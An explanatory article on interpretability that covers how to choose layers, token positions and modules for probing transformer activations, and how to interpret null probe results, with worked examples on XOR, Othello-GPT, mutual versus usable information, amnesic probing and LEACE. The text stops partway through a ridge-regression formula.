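# Choosing layers for probing transformers and interpreting null results

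## What a probe is and where in a transformer it can read

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries partway through its computation. A researcher runs the network on labeled inputs, records the activations (the vectors that its layers compute between input and output), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those vectors alone. The probe is usually linear, and the network stays frozen while the probe trains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives a general account of the method, which researchers have applied to parts of speech, verb tense and many other properties.

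Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a large language model represents the truth of a statement. The researcher collects sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and runs the model on them. Even a short sentence produces hundreds of vectors, and the probe normally takes only one per sentence, so the researcher has to choose. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, name two parts of this choice, the layer and the token position. A third is the module within the layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 work in which Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. After some preprocessing of the activations, their classifier told true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy. If it had reached only 50 percent, the result would have applied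 to layer 12, but it would have been easy to misread as a result about the whole model.

### The residual stream and its read points

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length, the embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, this vector has 4,096 entries. From then on the model keeps one such vector at every token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and a feedforward module, and each module computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, one layer performs two updates:

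$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(h_{\ell-1,1}),\dots,N(h_{\ell-1,t})\big)$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{FF}_\ell\big(N(h'_{\ell,t})\big)$$

$N$ is a normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters the module. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) treats putting a normalization before each module as standard. The normalization rescales only the module's input and leaves the stream unchanged.

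Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the same updates without $N$, for simplicity, and unroll them into a sum. If $a_{k,t}$ and $f_{k,t}$ are the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules of layer $k$, then

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_{k,t} + f_{k,t}\right).$$

So the stream after layer 20 is the embedding plus forty additions, and layer 21 adds two more. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a module adds stays there unless a later module removes it. A property can therefore be missing from the early layers, appear at some depth, and disappear later.

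The feedforward module at position $t$ works on position $t$ alone. Only attention carries information from one position to another, and in GPT-style models attention is causal, so the update at position $t$ depends only on positions 1 to $t$. In "The city of Paris is in France", the vectors at "Paris" therefore cannot depend on "France". If each city in the dataset appears equally often with its own country and with a wrong one, a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the city's position will score at chance, even if the model encodes which country each city is in.

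Poulis and colleagues read the final token, which is a period in all their statements, because they hold that causal attention ensures this position has aggregated information from the entire input. That claim is slightly too strong. Causal attention makes the whole input available at the last position, but only an experiment can show whether the attention modules bring the relevant part there.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next token. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer it is in a form that this one multiplication can turn into the prediction.

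A probe need not read the stream at the end of a layer, though this is the usual choice. Odonnat and colleagues count eight outputs per layer that a probe could take:

- the two normalized inputs;
- the attention output;
- the stream between the two modules;
- the three steps inside the feedforward module (a linear map, a nonlinear activation function and a second linear map);
- the stream at the end.

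In the vision transformers Odonnat and colleagues tested, the choice of where in a layer to read mattered a good deal. Across 270 pairings of a model with a dataset, the activation function inside the feedforward module gave the best-scoring vector in 64.8 percent of cases, and the residual stream at the end of the layer did so in 5.9 percent. They picked each winner afterwards, using test scores. The activation-function vectors also generally have more dimensions than the stream's, so a probe on them has more weights to fit. A probe can also read an average over positions instead of a single position, and Odonnat and colleagues did this by averaging each output over all image patches or text tokens.

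A read point is a combination of a layer, a token position and a module. A model with 40 layers and an input of 100 tokens has 4,000 read points for each type of module that appears once per layer.

| What the researcher reads | Vectors per input |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and one position | 1 |
| Residual stream at one position, after the embedding and every layer | 41 |
| Residual stream at all positions, after the embedding and every layer | 4,100 |
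| All eight outputs of every layer at all positions, plus the embeddings | 32,100 |

Work on truth often uses only the second row. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), for instance, uses Gemma 3 4B, whose 34 layers and embedding output give 35 vectors at the final prompt token for each of 85 prompts. Layer numbers need some care because some papers count from zero and others from one. To compare models, researchers use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.375, which corresponds to layer 15 in a 40-layer model.

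### Training and scoring a linear probe

For a yes-or-no label $y$, the usual linear probe is a logistic regression on the activation vector $h$ from one read point:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the further $h$ lies along it, the higher the probability. This is the sense of "direction" in the term "truth direction". For more than two classes, the formula becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, with one row of $W$ per class. Alain and Bengio (2016) use this form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

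Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Gradients from the probe don't update the network, so a researcher needs to compute the activations only once. With an image model, Alain and Bengio processed about 100 training samples a second when they ran the model each time, and about 6,000 when they read saved activations from disk. This speed makes it practical to train a separate probe for every layer.

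Choosing a probe's label takes as much thought as choosing its formula. Poulis and colleagues label a statement by whether it is correct. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses probes with nearly the same formula but labels a statement by whether the model outputs True or False under its instructions. When the instructions call for lying, the two labels differ, so a failure to predict one doesn't show whether the other can be predicted.

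A good score on the training data proves very little. The 85 prompts of the Gemma experiment are points in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a linear function can split that few points perfectly under practically any labeling, including a random one. The score on held-out examples is therefore the one that matters. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a common method to get it, an 80–20 split between training and test statements.

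Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold, normally $p=0.5$. Its chance level depends on the mix of labels. If 80 percent of the statements are true, always answering "true" gives 80 percent accuracy. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold or the mix of labels. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

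Accuracy and AUROC can disagree, so a probe that looks like a failure by accuracy alone may still usually score true statements higher than false ones. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two false ones score 0.75 and 0.6. All five scores are above 0.5, so the probe labels every statement true and its accuracy is 3/5, no better than a constant guess. But the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

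An AUROC far below 0.5 also shows that a probe has found something. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0. The probes ranked almost every pair of true and false statements the wrong way round, which requires as much information as ranking them correctly. They had evidently learned something systematic that flips under negation.

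### Depth in image classifiers and in language models

Researchers first trained classifiers of this kind on word embeddings, in 2015 by Belinkov's account. A year later, Alain and Bengio trained them on the layers of deep image networks and called them probes, comparing them to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. One of the networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A linear probe on its input had a validation error of 0.99. The error fell almost continuously with depth, to 0.76 about halfway through the network and 0.31 at the last of the sixteen places they probed inside it.

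Their explanation is that training pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This explanation depends on the probes predicting the same labels that the network had learned to predict. A language model learns to predict the next token, so nothing in its training requires truth, or any other property a researcher might choose, to be easiest to read at the end. Odonnat and colleagues make the same point about models that have to generalize across tasks. There is even some reason to expect abstract properties to be harder to read in the last layers, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that abstract concepts give way there to representations closer to the imminent output. The best layer for reading truth is often somewhere in the middle.

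### Null results

A null result is a probe score that cannot be distinguished from chance or from a control baseline, which is the score of the same procedure on shuffled labels, arbitrary labels or the input text alone. The baseline matters because chance can be too lenient or too strict a standard. Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, and its random features still lowered the test error from 8 to 2 percent, so a low error there is not evidence of learning.

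*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides text-only baselines for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an influential study of linear truth representations. A classifier given only the wording of the statements scores near 0.5 on most of these datasets. In one transfer test, where training and test statements come from different datasets, it scores 0.50, while the published probes score 0.96 and 0.99. Those probes clearly use information that the wording does not supply.

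The results are less clear in another transfer test, which trains on statements of the form "larger than" and tests on "smaller than". The text-only classifier has an accuracy of 0.00, presumably because the word patterns that went with "true" in training go with "false" in testing. The published probe scores 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on the larger Llama-2-70B. The 0.55 looks like a null result next to chance accuracy of 0.50, but it is far above what the wording alone would produce, and readers would miss this if a report gave the score without the text-only baseline.

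It is harder to tell what a null result means. Belinkov quotes an early probing paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. They give two explanations for a low score, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. A third is that the information is at another read point. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts about cities perform almost perfectly from early or middle layers on, while probes for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" perform well only from much later layers. Someone who kept using an early layer for arithmetic because it had worked for cities could easily have concluded that the model does not represent whether a sum is right.

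Showing that a model does not represent truth is harder than showing that it does, partly because the negative claim covers every read point, while one good read point is enough to support the positive claim. In the 40-layer example, a single probe on the residual stream tests only one of 4,100 read points.

Broad negative claims are sometimes defensible. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half, and their probes showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed part. They concluded that this part was dead, which was defensible because they had placed probes along it and limited their claim to it.

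Probing every read point can produce many false positives. If none of the 4,100 read points carried any information, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 205 of them. At each read point, a linear probe can detect only the information that a linear function can extract from the vector, which may be much less than the vector contains.

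## Information that is present, readable or used

The claim that a model "does not represent truth at layer 12" can mean at least three things. The activations may carry no information about whether the statement is true, so no method could recover it. The information may be present in a form that the chosen kind of probe cannot read. Or a probe may read it easily while nothing later in the network depends on it. A probe's score is direct evidence only about readability. Inferring presence or use requires a further argument, which differs between a high score and a null result.

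### Mutual information and usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures presence. Let $Y$ be the label and $h$ the activation vector at one read point. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at $h$, which is 1 bit when true and false statements are equally common. $H(Y\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

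$$I(h;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h).$$

The mutual information between the activations and the label is zero when they are statistically independent, and it equals $H(Y)$ when the activations determine the label. The definition does not limit how much computation recovering the label may take. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break the cipher.

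Xu and colleagues propose a measure that takes the analyst's limits into account, which they call V-information. It starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. A predictor $f$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability $f[h](y)$ for each label $y$, and $f[\varnothing]$ is its guess when it gets no activations. The V-information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big].$$

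The first term is the cross-entropy of the best constant guess, and the second is that of the best probe in the family. With balanced labels, the constant guess has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. If the best logistic regression lowers this to 0.4 bits, the activations contain 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about the label. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor always be able to ignore its input, so V-information is never negative.

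If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. For a smaller family that still contains the best constant guess, V-information cannot exceed mutual information, because no predictor can push its expected cross-entropy below $H(Y\mid h)$. A probe that reliably beats the constant guess on held-out data therefore shows that the information is present, but if a probe fails to beat it, the mutual information could still be anywhere between zero and its maximum. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a label in a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with the activations but low usable information.

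### What a layer can lose and what it can gain

By the data processing inequality, applying a function to a variable cannot increase the variable's mutual information with anything else. Each layer of a transformer is a function of the layer before. Write $S_\ell=(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,T})$ for the residual stream at all $T$ positions after layer $\ell$, with $S_0$ for the embeddings. In a network with $L$ layers,

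$$I(S_0;Y)\ \ge\ I(S_1;Y)\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ I(S_L;Y).$$

So if information about truth is absent from every position in layer 12, it is also absent from every later layer and from the model's predictions. By the same inequality, if the model answers "true" or "false" better than chance, every layer must contain the relevant information at some position, whatever the probes scored there. A good probe score at layer 20 likewise proves that every earlier layer contained the information somewhere.

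The argument applies only to the whole residual stream. A single module's output can lack information that later layers still have, because the stream carries it past the module. Tokens the model samples while writing an answer also count as new input, so they can add information that the prompt did not contain.

A single position can gain information from one layer to the next. The period at the end of "The city of Paris is in France." starts with the same embedding whatever the statement, so its mutual information with truth is zero before the first layer. Attention can then bring in information from earlier positions, raising the mutual information to as much as 1 bit. A null result at the final position in an early layer therefore does not show whether that position contains the information in later layers, even if the information really was absent in the early one.

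For many labels, presence in a whole layer is a very weak requirement. The wording of a simple factual statement determines whether it is true, so the embeddings contain all the information about its truth before the model computes anything. Later layers can only preserve or lose that information, so if presence were all that mattered, a probe might as well read the input.

V-information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage. Their example is decryption. A plain text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label, since unlimited computation can turn either into the other. But a language-processing system can predict the label from the plain text and almost never from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information. Layers of a network can do the same, so probe scores can rise with depth without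 any new information, only a change of format. If information were truly absent from a whole layer, it would also be absent from later layers, but chance-level probe scores at every position of that layer don't establish that it is absent.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that probes identified the token at the current position very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. They found this pattern across models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained a separate probe at each layer, using 50-token windows of Wikipedia articles. Each probe applied a linear map plus an offset to the activation vector and chose the token whose input embedding in the model was closest to the result.

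Someone who had probed only the middle layers might have concluded that the model throws token identity away at that point. The later recovery makes this unlikely, and for models with causal attention the argument can be made exact. Fixing the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$ also fixes the vectors at their positions, so $h_{\ell,t}$ is a function of $h_{\ell-1,t}$ alone, and the data processing inequality gives

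$$I(h_{\ell,t};x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \le\ I(h_{\ell-1,t};x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The vector at a position can't regain information about its own token that the preceding text doesn't supply. If a probe's accuracy recovers, either the information was already there in a less readable form, or attention has brought in context from which the probe can predict the token. The accuracy curves alone don't show which explanation is right, but both are compatible with a good deal of information surviving the middle layers. The inequality doesn't apply to KaLM-Embedding, one of the models in the study, because its full attention lets later positions pick up a token's identity and pass it back.

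Rizwan and colleagues also tested how well each layer's sentence vectors served tasks that depend on meaning. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped or stagnated in the same middle layers where wording was harder to recover, while scores for reranking stayed roughly constant. These results are evidence against explaining that difficulty as a shift from wording to meaning.

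### When the class means coincide

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for when linear probes cannot read a label from activations. It proves that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the mean activation vector is the same for every class. (Cross-entropy is convex, and "linear" here allows for an offset such as $b$.) Equivalently, every entry of the activation vector has zero covariance with the label.

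One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing every example by the mean of its class can only lower the expected loss or leave it the same. If all the class means coincide, this replacement turns every example into the same point, and the predictor can do no better than a constant. For the other direction, take a logistic probe with two classes, let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the class means. The best constant guess has $w=0$ and predicts $\pi$ for everything. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w$ at that point is

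$$\mathbb E\big[(\pi-Y)\,h\big]=\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_0-\mu_1).$$

If the means differ at all, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step of $w$ in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ predicts better than the constant guess. Real activations should therefore rarely be exactly unreadable by this standard. A null result from a linear probe will often mean only that the difference in means was too small to detect with the examples available.

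The XOR problem is the best-known case in which the activations fully determine the label but the class means coincide. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is the product $ab$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Label $ab$ | $a+b$ | $\lvert a+b\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $2$ | $2$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
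| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-2$ | $2$ |

The two positive points, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, average to zero, and so do the two negative points, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The mutual information between the activations and the label is a full bit, but the linear V-information is zero. AUROC is also 0.5 along every direction. Along a direction $(u,v)$, the positives score $\pm(u+v)$ and the negatives score $\pm(u-v)$. If one pair is more spread out, it has one point above both points of the other pair and one below both, so a positive outranks a negative exactly half the time. If the spreads are equal, counting ties as half also gives 0.5.

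A threshold set by hand can still beat the constant guess on accuracy. Calling a point positive when $a+b>1$ gets three of the four cases right, while a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. But a logistic regression trained on these four points would converge to $w=0$ and give every point a probability of 0.5 instead of finding that threshold.

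AUROC isn't a convex loss either. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the class means are equal. Suppose the positives score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction and all the negatives score 0. Both means are zero, but a random positive outranks a random negative two times in three, for an AUROC of 0.67. If the means are also equal in every other direction, a logistic probe fitted to its optimum would output a constant and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data. Strictly, then, a null result from a trained probe shows only that training didn't find an informative linear score, and another linear score might still rank the examples better than chance.

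A feedforward layer can remove the XOR problem in one step. With ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)=\lvert a+b\rvert=1+ab.$$

Once the layer has added this quantity to the residual stream as a new coordinate, a linear probe can recover the label perfectly. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer, but the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The layer has put a label that the activations already determined into linear form, although a researcher comparing the two layers might say, less exactly, that the network "learns the label" here.

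The XOR problem also disappears if the researcher splits the data by $b$. The label equals $a$ when $b=+1$ and $-a$ when $b=-1$, so a linear probe succeeds within each group but fails on the pooled data, where the two opposite relationships cancel. He and colleagues found a related effect in image embeddings. They erased one attribute from embeddings of face photographs using LEACE, which makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, then looked for that attribute among images that shared a second attribute. In tests across 85 attribute pairs and four image models, the erased attribute was still detectable within such subsets in every model. In chest X-rays, a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A label can therefore be readable within subsets of a dataset even when probing the pooled data gives a null result.

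*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a general limit on proving absence. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's representations of those inputs must differ. If the outputs are the same, the representations may still differ, and the probe can certify that a distinction is absent only where it loses no information from the representation it reads. The result is correct, but it concerns pairs of individual inputs, and a chance-level score isn't evidence of absence just because the probe meets this condition. In the XOR example, the linear score $a+2b$ takes the values 3, −1, 1 and −3 on the four points, so it distinguishes all four, but its AUROC for the label is still 0.5.

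### Othello-GPT

The best-known false alarm of this kind comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in sequences of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. To test whether its activations represented the state of the board, they trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white.

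Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer of nonlinear units reduced the error to 1.7 percent at the best layer. The same nonlinear probes had an error of 26.2 percent on a randomly initialized network, so they weren't just working out the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe on the same model but changed the labels for the same discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The linear probe's error fell below 1 percent in the deeper layers.

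This is the XOR problem in a real network. For an occupied square, let $a=+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $b=+1$ if that player is Black, with each $-1$ otherwise. The disc is black exactly when $ab=+1$. If the network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, the disc's colour is their product, and there is no linear signal for a probe trained on both players' turns to learn. The reported errors roughly fit this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that perfectly told occupied squares from empty ones but guessed every colour would be wrong about 25 percent of the time. The linear probes did only slightly better.

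The linear probes' null result correctly showed that black and white were hard to read linearly from those activations. It would have become a false null if Li and colleagues had inferred that the model has no representation of the board, but their nonlinear probes kept them from doing so. Splitting the data by player would also have prevented this error, because "black" and "mine" are the same label on Black's turns.

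Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board representation, which a probe score cannot show. They edited activations to change a disc on the represented board, and the model's predictions shifted toward moves legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues made the edits using their nonlinear probes, while Nanda and colleagues moved activations along a linear direction.

### How powerful a probe should be

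Othello-GPT suggests that an easy remedy for a null result from a linear probe is to run a nonlinear probe as well. Other cases are less clear. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve a problem from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with a setting for how much it reasons before answering. In one test the label was whether the majority of five sampled answers to a math problem was correct, and in another it was the share of sampled answers that were correct. They compared linear probes with a small neural network of 256 hidden units.

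| Reasoning setting | Majority correct, linear (AUROC) | Majority correct, nonlinear (AUROC) | Success rate, linear (rank correlation) | Success rate, nonlinear (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

At the high setting, the nonlinear probe recovered signal that the linear probe had lost, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning leaves the success signal in place but makes it less linearly separable. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. At the medium setting, the linear probe did slightly better. The AUROC figures are averages over three collections of problems, one of which has only 30 test questions, and the model at its high setting got 28 of them right. If the three collections count equally, a difference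 of 0.36 between the probes on that collection, with its two failures, would produce the whole gap. Each kind of probe also used its own best layer and token position, so the two scores may not come from the same activations.

In the success-rate columns, the nonlinear probe scored 0.11 where the linear one scored 0.40. A network with ReLU units can reproduce any linear function, since $w\cdot h=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot h)$, so at any one read point the V-information of the nonlinear family cannot be lower than that of the linear family. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal may have become less accessible, but the linear score shows that a good part of it was accessible. A more likely reason is that the nonlinear probe fitted poorly, since this test had only 640 training problems. If they had run only the nonlinear probe, 0.11 would have looked close to a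 null result.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about how powerful a probe should be. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because they want to estimate mutual information. The entropy of the label minus any probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Restricting the probe to simple functions would only make the estimate worse.

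Mutual information is a poor measure of what a network has done. By the data processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about a label than the text does, a consequence Pimentel and colleagues accept. A sufficiently strong probe could in principle read the label from the embeddings, so its success at layer 12 may be due to the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raises the related worry that a flexible probe can memorize even arbitrary labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure how easily a probe can extract a label, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

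The two camps are partly answering different questions, and using a simple probe makes a high score more informative but a null result less so. A high score is informative because a simple probe could not have done much computation itself. A null result from the same probe supports only the claim that the label isn't available in a simple form at that read point. If a stronger probe also fails after training properly, that rules out many more ways of encoding the label and makes absence more plausible. It still cannot prove absence, because, as an extreme possibility mentioned by Belrose and colleagues, a representation could encode a label cryptographically, and no practical probe would find it.

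Strong probes also have more ways to fail. On the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a network with 256 hidden units has more than a million. Xu and colleagues note that a complex family of predictors can overfit and that an overly simple one may be unable to express the relationship. After a null result from a linear probe, it is therefore sensible to add a modest nonlinear probe and confirm that it does at least as well as the linear probe on a label the linear probe can read. If it doesn't, its failures are hard to interpret.

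Linear probes are still a principled starting point because attention and feedforward modules begin by multiplying the normalized stream by matrices, so a module can pick up a linearly readable label in its first operation. But the same modules then apply nonlinear functions, and one layer of these is enough for the XOR example. According to Belrose and colleagues, a family of predictors must be expressive enough relative to the model before the failure of all its members shows that the model cannot use the label. Linear functions are not expressive enough when several layers of nonlinear computation follow the read point.

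### Readable information that the model does not use

A high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information either. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed their sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. Some models were trained only on pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not have helped them with the task. Others were trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For one type of model, probing accuracy was 82.8 percent after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after ordinary training, with chance at 50 percent. Across all the types they tested, accuracy ranged from about 78 to 83 percent and differed little between the two kinds of training.

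Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the word vectors were randomly initialized instead, probing accuracy for tense dropped to between 60 and 63 percent. None of these models was a transformer, and the probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, but neither detail changes the conclusion that information in the input stays available until some layer discards it, whether or not the model uses it.

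A more direct test of whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) did this with BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed from the activations the directions the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did clearly better than guessing the most common class. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

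A probe for fine-grained parts of speech was 89.5 percent accurate. Removing that property cut the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while removing random directions cut it to 56.5 percent. A probe for whether a word begins a phrase was nearly as accurate, at 85.1 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for a constant guess. But removing that property slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across the six properties tested, probing accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

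Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already processed the information about phrases, so the result doesn't show that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries. Those numbers are also for words that BERT could see. When the researchers masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, against 0.3 for removing random directions. This effect is small, but in the opposite direction from the result for visible words.

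The layer where removing a property does the most damage also depends on the method of removal. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of the earlier procedure reduced the rank of the activations by 360 and still left part of speech readable above the majority guess. LEACE made it linearly unreadable with a reduction of 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with the earlier procedure and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more credible because LEACE disturbs the activations much less. Linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers, so the best layer for reading it isn't the layer where removing it matters most.

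Elazar and colleagues also claim that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores at random. This is too strong for linear probes. In the XOR example, suppose the model's answer depends on $ab$. Just before the feedforward layer that computes $\lvert a+b\rvert$, every linear probe for the label scores at chance, yet the answer depends entirely on $a$ and $b$ at that point. Linear erasure would also miss this dependence. The class means are already equal, so LEACE would leave both the activations and the model's answer unchanged.

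## How the geometry of the residual stream affects a probe

A linear probe can fail even where a label is linearly readable, because training may not find the right weights. The difficulty of finding them depends on how long the activation vectors are, how unevenly they spread over the available directions, and how many features overlap. These geometric properties vary with depth, so a probe's score can rise or fall between layers that contain the same readable information.

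### Changing the coordinates

Suppose the activations at one layer are an invertible linear transformation of those at another, $h'=Ah+c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a fixed vector. Take any probe on $h$ with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and set

$$w'=(A^{-1})^{\top}w,\qquad b'=b-w'\cdot c.$$

Then

$$w'\cdot h'+b'=w\cdot h+w'\cdot c+b-w'\cdot c=w\cdot h+b.$$

The new probe gives every example the same score as the old one, so its accuracy, AUROC and cross-entropy are the same too. The construction also works in reverse, which means that the best linear probe is exactly as good at one layer as at the other. Stretching, rotating or shifting the activations can neither create nor destroy linearly readable information. (A decoder with fixed weights lacks this protection, because nobody refits it to the new coordinates.)

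This guarantee applies to the best probe in the family, which may not be the one that training finds. Training often includes an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. Suppose the activations at a late layer are 100 times those at an early one. The early-layer probe then needs weights 100 times larger to make the same predictions, so its penalty is 10,000 times larger for the same $\lambda$.

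Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and a good probe at the early layer needs a weight vector of length 10. Its penalty is 1. A constant guess on balanced labels has no penalty and a cross-entropy of only 0.69 nats, so training will end up close to the constant guess. At the late layer, the same probe needs a weight vector of length 0.1, and its penalty is a negligible 0.0001.

Ridge regression, which fits the label by least squares with an L2 penalty, has an exact solution that shows what the penalty does. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, write it for centered activations $h$ and labels $y$ as

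$$w=(C+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[h\,y],$$

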